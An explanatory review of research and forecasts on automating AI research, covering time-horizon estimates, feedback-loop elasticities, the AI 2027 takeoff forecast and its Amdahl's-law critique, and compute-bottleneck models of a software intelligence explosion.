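Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the human-only share from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI takes over tasks from shortest to longest, and uses 96 tasks that METR timed people doing to estimate how much of the work is in longer tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, and counts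 only the software part.

Tadepalli then estimates how many times each limit doubles when total research effort doubles. The ceiling set by people doubles 3.45 times (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency of AI doubles 1.07 times (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration requires both figures to be above 1. Both central estimates are, though the one for efficiency only just. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough, but its efficiency did not improve fast enough. He warns that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span noisy evidence.

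Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws. At the central values, people would become the tighter limit only if the human-only share shrank at less than about a third of the estimated rate. A remaining human part would therefore do little to prevent an explosion unless it were much harder to automate than the tasks METR has timed. It could still slow progress in the meantime, because both conditions concern the long run.

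The efficiency estimate is also the least certain number in the calculation. Tadepalli averages four measurements, which range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

### Two feedback loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the loop as a whole instead of dividing research into tasks. Its basic model has two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms directly make further improvements either easier to find, because researchers have more to build on, or harder, because the easy ideas are gone. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvements.

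The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the loops' strengths gives the total. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up improvement by 0.5%. The loop through capabilities then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth slows unless someone adds people or chips. If 1% more capable AI sped up improvement by 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.06 and growth would accelerate without those additions.

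A shortage of human labour weakens the link from AI capabilities to new improvements. If agents can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack taste, making them more capable adds less and less once the other parts limit progress. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shorter piece with the same title, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call this link the most uncertain one.

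Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale across many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. From this and the relationship between training compute and index scores, they find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

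The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would require a more than ninefold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

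They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the uplift is self-reported. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would correspond to only about 4% per point.

Other evidence could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and a return of 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

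The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a 19% gain. The most direct test would be a randomised trial that gives researchers models of different capability and measures how much research they complete. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish what they spend on running AI for research and how well agents do on real training problems. METR describes the current calculation as "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

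This result conflicts with Tadepalli's less than it seems to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been while people did much of the research, while Tadepalli asks what happens once the human-only share has become small. A loop that is too weak now could become strong enough as less of the work has to wait for people.

### Whether the last tasks fall as fast as the first

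Tadepalli keeps μ constant, so AI takes over the remaining human work at the same proportional rate whether people still do 50% of the work or 0.5%. The evidence for this is thin. Only 15 of the tasks METR timed took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. If the curve is fitted to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, the estimated share of remaining work that each doubling of the horizon automates falls from 60% to 30%.

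Tadepalli's other central values require only about 23%, so even 30% would be enough. If σ were 0, the requirement would rise to 49%. His condition also depends on moving displaced researchers to the remaining tasks, which becomes less plausible as fewer tasks remain. After ten doublings with μ = 1, all the staff would be working on a thousandth of the tasks. If the extra people didn't help at all, the ceiling would double about 2.1 times, instead of 3.45, for each doubling of research effort, which is still more than once.

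However, a task's length may be a poor guide to which tasks AI will automate last. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they need little outside context. Choosing a research direction might take only an afternoon, yet lack automatic scoring and a clear scope and need a lot of outside context. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

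*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only up to a certain height. It soon clears the low branches and leaves the high ones to people. An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model, is consistent with this comparison. Agents found cheap ways to speed up its training at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while returns to spending on people diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might find harder improvements.

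AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI makes only one cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI starts to help with the other stage. They also think progress on algorithms could accelerate without similar gains in work that is hard to check. The loop might then produce AI that is superhuman at optimising code but not at most other cognitive work.

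Judgement also shows some signs of becoming easier to automate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was comparing its own models, and the comparison tested choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than deciding which project to start.

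If automation stalled near the end, progress could still be fast. In a simple forecasting model by Kwa, also among METR's notes, AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. If automation never went further, then with σ = 0.5 the last 1% would cap research input at 100 times its old level if people stayed on their current tasks, and at 10,000 times if they could all move to the remaining ones.

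## The AI 2027 forecast and the objection that the slowest step sets the pace

Tadepalli and Cunningham's group ask whether the development loop would keep accelerating. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for that acceleration. In its scenario, AI systems at a fictional company take over all the company's coding by March 2027 and become superhuman at everything by December. At the time of publication, the writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

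In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how they estimated the length of this last stretch. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Eli Lifland also works. "Takeoff" means AI's rise from roughly human abilities to far greater ones.

### The milestones

In the AI 2027 forecast, the period from human-level to superhuman AI begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. People still choose the experiments and interpret the results.

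A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and number. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human researcher. The AI 2027 forecast bases the size of this lead on the gap between the company's median and best researchers. If the best researcher is 5 times as productive as the median one, the superintelligent researcher is 5 × 5 = 25 times as productive as the best. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task. The move from human-level to superhuman AI therefore corresponds roughly to the last two steps, from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.

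### From years of human work to months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need without AI's help, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. They then estimate how much AI speeds up software progress at the start and end of the step, and assume that the speed-up grows exponentially in between. If people would need H years and the speed-up rises from a to b, the step takes

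(H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years

For the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, H is 19 years and the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. The step therefore takes 19/25 × 0.9/2.3, or 0.30 years, which matches the median from the forecast's simulation. The table applies the formula to all three steps.

| Step | People alone | Speed-up from AI | Time taken | With speed-ups half as large |
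|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 7.1 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |

The first row leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. On these central values, AI does 118 years of human work in about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole stretch is longer, at about a year, because some simulated outcomes are extremely long. Their 80% interval for how long the last step would take people without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

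Halving the speed-up throughout the middle step doubles the step's length, from 3.6 months to 7.1. Halving only the final speed-up, from 250 to 125, adds one month, while halving only the initial one adds more than two. About three-quarters of the time passes in the first half of the step, when the speed-up is smallest.

These speed-ups apply only to software. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, so they expect overall progress to speed up by only about half as much.

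### Where the estimates come from

The 19 years come from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI system matches the company's median researcher after about ten years of total research at the 2025 rate. They guess that people would need five more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher, which multiplies total effort by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort must be multiplied by 1.5 twice, which takes it from 15 years to about 34 and adds 19 years.

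That result is very sensitive to the five-year guess. If the earlier gap took ten years instead, the next would take 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the guess is 1 to 25 years, which would make the next gap anywhere from about two years to almost 400.

The forecasters also assume much higher returns to research effort than Davidson does. In their central case, each doubling of total effort doubles the value of AI's research work about four times, whereas Davidson's recent estimate for software is 1.2 doublings. They think estimates like his miss entirely new abilities, because such estimates mostly measure how much less computing power it takes to match an older system. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess engines. But if 1.2 were right, the middle step would require about 200 years of human work, which would take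 about three years even at the forecast's speed-ups.

The speed-ups are partly guesswork too. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to write code about 100 times as fast, but to speed up software progress only fivefold, because people still have to discuss results and experiments still have to run. For the superhuman AI researcher, they multiplied a list of separate gains and got a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high. Two methods based on small surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

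One of those methods starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have the same computers. They have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would cut their pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Adding more researchers and making them all as good as the best raises the speed-up, while having many copies of the same researcher lowers it.

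The rise from 25 to 250 depends on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right things from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone's research taste were as good as the best employee's instead of the median employee's. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best person, which gives a factor of about ten. Nobody has experience with research taste beyond the human range, so the survey can't establish whether better taste would continue to speed up progress at the same rate there.

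### One slow hour in a working year

A full-time working year has about 2,000 hours. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up would therefore allow only about one hour of that work to stay at its old speed, even if everything else took no time. A 250-fold speed-up would allow about eight hours, or one working day.

The forum essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions whether AI research could become so uniformly fast. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety. As models become more complex, the companies will probably need new kinds of expertise. The essay predicts that some of this work will take longer to automate than the rest. If AI research has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI barely helps with ten of them, then at least 1% of the work stays almost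 as slow as before, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They imagine an AI system that chooses experiments very well but doesn't speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. If each chosen experiment is four times as informative, the company learns four times as much from the same number of experiments. If the system also takes no time to choose them, the company can run twice as many in the same time and learn eight times as much, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the speed-up at 2.

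The critic accepts that choosing better experiments can make up for some slow work, but doubts that it can make up for all of it. Better experiments don't remove the need to clean the data or test a model for safety. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which the critic expects AI to acquire well after it can run them.

### Two replies to the critic

One commenter on the essay replied that the milestones already take the slowest activities into account. An AI system that can't do some essential part of a researcher's job is not yet a superhuman AI researcher. A system that qualifies can also do the critic's ten difficult activities, 30 times as fast as people. If those activities make up 1% of the work, the ceiling on the overall speed-up rises from 100 times to 3,000 times. The commenter thought any remaining limit would have to come from computing power. Even so, the commenter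 thought the forecast's speed-ups were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

Another commenter argued that Amdahl's law could favor AI, because people might be especially slow at one crucial part of AI research and AI might be especially good at it. Suppose that 199 activities take people one year each and the last takes them 100 years. If the activities run in parallel, people need 100 years. An AI system that takes twice as long as people on some of the 199, but is 100 times as fast on the last one, would finish in two years.

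The critic replied that no single serial task dominates AI research in this way and asked which task it was, but nobody in the discussion named one. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on a weaker version of the argument that doesn't need such a task. If people often choose poor experiments, an AI system that chooses better ones could make the whole process more productive, even if choosing takes little of anyone's time.

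### Definitions and facts

The critic conceded that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. The critic had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system with a narrower set of skills, which would still need people for other work. Difficult tasks would then reduce the speed-up after the milestone, whereas under the forecasters' definition they delay the milestone.

That part of the dispute is about definitions, but the length of the delay is a question of fact. The critic thought 1.5 to 10 years of unaided human work was unreasonably short for the step from superhuman coder to a researcher with such broad skills. If the step needed 20 years of human work instead of four, it would take two years at the forecast's speed-ups instead of about five months. If the superhuman coder also only doubled the pace of progress at first, because so many activities still needed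 people, the step would take more than three and a half years.

What counts as AI research is also partly a matter of definition. Lifland would include everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research, but would treat data collection separately. Under either definition, a company still has to get the data, and any time it spends waiting for data makes the takeoff longer.

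Lifland and the critic also disagree about how unevenly AI's skills will improve. Lifland expects research taste to be a fairly general skill, and he thinks an AI system able to do months of coding will already have learned to cope with vague goals and little feedback. Some newer evidence supports him. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. But the testers could verify the answers to those tasks, and the critic is mostly concerned with work that has no verifiable answers.

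The milestone definitions also remove people from the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. The last two steps would take people 114 years, but in the table AI completes them in about five and a half months. If people kept 1% of the original work and did it at their old pace, their part alone would take 1.14 years, and the whole transition would take about 19 months. If they kept 10%, it would take almost 12 years. These figures treat research as steps done one after another, so they leave out any gain from better-chosen experiments, but they show how much the forecast depends on people having almost nothing left to do.

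### Other forecasters' answers

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates for Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement. Three of them gave a median of 11.5 years to go from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one if people did the research alone, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But their median with AI's help was one year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate. Dividing the first median by the second gives an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 64 in the original forecast. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two groups disagreed more about the speed-up than about how long people alone would take.

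METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question in a pilot study with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress in those two years would then be three times as fast as in the earlier period. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

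Participants then answered again, assuming that AI outperformed human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups gave much less weight to AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, because many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

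A threefold speed-up lasting two years is a smaller acceleration than any that *AI 2027* forecasts after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. Even at half the software figure, overall progress would be about 12 times as fast by then. METR warns that the sample was small, that some of the medians are fragile and that participants may have understood the question differently. The study also dates from August 2025, well before METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic.

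Some forecasts don't cover the takeoff. Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), treats research taste and software engineering as one skill, so it can't estimate how much AI with superhuman taste would further speed up research.

### How the forecast has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was surprisingly slow. They calculated that if the rest of the scenario also ran at 65% of its original pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and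 staff, the dates became mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of this period was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The rise from their earlier estimate may partly reflect the fact that they had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. They also listed several predictions for mid-2026 that had not come true. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario describes, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. Reality was much further behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up software research than on the other measures, partly because Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. Of their measures,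 this is the closest to the speed-ups in the takeoff forecast. Nothing they have graded so far tests the takeoff itself, because no AI system has reached the first milestone.

Their August update also changed the takeoff model to account for the time a company needs to train an AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. In his personal forecast, Brendan Halstead, the third author, also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would set a six-month minimum for the first part of the takeoff, from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. This is close to the critic's concern, although Halstead treats it as a possible delay rather than a lasting limit on speed.

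The project has moved its dates for the start of the takeoff earlier since early 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the amount by which this speed-up exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. That excess would have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months and put the milestone in spring 2028. The twofold figure is a judgement, based partly on the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported.

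In November, after METR published its findings from inside Anthropic, Kokotajlo shortened his forecast again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project's latest update goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

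Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work inside AI companies points to slower progress. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. As with OpenAI's success rates, changes in what researchers hand over to the agents make the trend hard to interpret. But the comparison includes some of the vague, messy work that benchmarks leave out and that the critic expected to hold research back.

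## A laboratory with no human researchers: what would still take time

Once AI does every step of AI research, people no longer limit the speed-up. But experiments still have to run and new models still have to train, and AI researchers have to wait for the results however fast they think. Removing people therefore speeds up progress only to the extent that people were slowing it down.

### Three imaginary companies

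*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, asks how much progress a company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less skilled. It uses the answer to guess how much the company would gain if its researchers were faster, more numerous and more skilled. The argument is mainly Ryan Greenblatt's, an AI safety researcher, and it compares three companies.

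| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All as good as the median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a company that has hired quickly | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company gets the same total computing, equal to 10 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) running for a year. The number of chips varies to keep this total the same. NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's researchers are AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them 50 years of working time. Their chips run no faster than anyone else's, so a month-long training run still takes a month, which feels to them like four years.

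Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, having more and better staff with more time to think would make the same amount of computing at least ten times as productive. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by 50 again, and staff by 50 instead of five. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

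This works only if better staff help about as much as worse staff hurt. A farm would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt raises this example himself, and replies that AI research has already progressed with very different mixes of people and chips. Its computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if extra researchers stopped helping at today's mix. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, and who would have just as much reason to suspect that faster researchers would add little to their own companies.

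He concedes some differences. People lose time whenever they start something new, and that time is a larger share of a week than of a year. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gets more researchers as good as a few that NormalCorp already has. If a handful of excellent people produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp's loss is larger than AutomatedCorp's gain.

A commenter raised a more serious problem. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and can't finish a normal pretraining run, which takes longer than a week. It would flounder, but mostly because it would be using methods designed for a company with far more staff per chip. A company that had always been slow would have spread each training run over enough chips to finish it in a day, and would have automated the routine comparisons that people now set up by hand. The commenter still expected such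 a company to progress more slowly than NormalCorp, but had no idea by how much.

This weakens the argument considerably. The tenfold loss comes from both a lack of researchers' time and the shock of a sudden reorganisation. AutomatedCorp would have to reorganise too, but its 200,000 researchers, thinking 50 times as fast as people, could do so quickly. The shock inflates the loss more than it reduces the gain, so a guess based on symmetry will probably be too high.

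### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Greenblatt's estimate covers only the jump when AI takes over the research. What happens next depends on whether better AI researchers improve AI faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this with a toy model that holds the stock of chips fixed.

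The model starts with a single AI researcher writing one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the first doubling takes two papers and each later one takes three times as many as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each later doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and any number of doublings fits into eight months. Progress accelerates when the number of papers per doubling grows by a factor of less than two.

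Forethought calls the number of software doublings per doubling of total research effort the returns to software research, r. An improvement counts as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips, so r includes gains in capability as well as efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the exponent is zero, and software keeps doubling at a constant pace. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. With r = 3, the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, yet software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. Forethought compares that very roughly to a year of today's AI progress from software and hardware together.

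In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) reach their central estimate of 1.2 for r by starting with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They multiply this by 2, because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and by another 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run. That gives about 4. They then reduce it to 3 because computing for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger computers to design new algorithms for. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because some of the easier improvements will be gone by the time AI does all the research.

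Small changes to this calculation can change its result substantially. The factor of 2 is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to 1.7, but using it lowers r to about 1, and the acceleration disappears. Their range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 is therefore more informative than the central value. They put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%.

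Chan and colleagues use more recent estimates of r from three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, these imply that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from today's pace, with no initial jump, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

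### Years of progress in one year

To turn r into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden also need the size of the initial jump in the pace of software progress and how much software can still improve on given hardware. They assume that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally skilled systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research work. In a simple economic model, the extra thinking speed makes software progress about 5.5 times as fast and the extra copies multiply that by 2.8, for a total of about 15. Surveys of researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

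They estimate how far AI is from the limits by comparing it with the human brain. Training the first AI system that can do all AI research might take 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses in 30 years of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that matching the brain's efficiency would mean two to six tenfold improvements. They guess that another four to ten are possible beyond that, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and because biology restricts how brains can process it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total of 6 to 16 tenfold improvements equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Much of this is guesswork, as they acknowledge.

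In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. They also allow for researchers getting in each other's way, which makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual. With every input at its central value, software progress starts at 8 times the old pace, peaks at a little over 9 times after less than three months, and then slows, so most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which would take six and a half years at the old pace of four doublings a year. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to computing, this equals a little over three years of overall AI progress.

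Varying the inputs gives these approximate probabilities:

| Overall AI progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

Even with no people involved, there is about an 80% chance in the model that the speed-up never averages tenfold or more over a year. The model holds computing fixed, so it leaves out the faster progress that growth in computing would bring. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand a result or check that it is safe. In Davidson and Houlden's rough comparison, the median forecast in *AI 2027* falls at about the fastest fifth of their outcomes.

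If the machine steps are this slow, a small human share makes less difference. Suppose a fully automated laboratory would do research 8 times as fast as people did. Under Amdahl's law, keeping 1% of the original work for people would reduce the speed-up only to 7.5, while keeping 10% would reduce it to 4.7. People would have to keep about 43% to reduce it to 2.

### What five researchers expected

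Some of the estimates for the initial jump come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the same 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate, and to estimate how long several years of normal progress would then take.

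| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

The researchers disagreed about how fast progress would be and whether it would speed up or slow down. Researchers 1 and 5 gave answers that imply it would accelerate, while researcher 4's answers imply a fast start followed by a slowdown.

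Most interviewees expected the main constraint to be how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments already had to wait for computing power, so more staff would not help enormously. The interviewees differed most on how much more a very capable staff could learn from the same chips. Researcher 1 thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 15%, whereas researcher 3 thought they would make it two to four times as fast. One interviewee argued that good researchers already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. Another suspected that a small fraction of experiments produces most of the value, in which case choosing more of those could help a great deal.

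Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research, so none of the five could draw on experience with them.

### Computing for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. The measure is again an elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and computing. If σ is above 1, more AI researchers can compensate for a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the chips limit research input however many researchers are added. Progress could then keep accelerating only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a fixed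 human staff would eventually cause an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, though not every company existed for the whole period. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. They found that the companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, which implies that computing and researchers are good substitutes. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58.

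They then repeated the calculation with a different measure of computing, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Such experiments get more expensive as the models grow. Their cost rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that staff can't replace large experiments. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

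The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, but the second calculation depends on how that number changed. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

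Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software progress could become if researchers were unlimited and computing stayed fixed. The formula is the same as the earlier one for people who stay on their own tasks, but the scarce input is now computing, with a weight of one-half.

| σ between researchers and computing | Highest possible pace of software progress, compared with today's |
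|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates of σ for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. A value of about 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, would cap the pace of progress below Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial jump alone. They assume that σ is 1, so their probabilities are too high if computing limits progress more than this implies.

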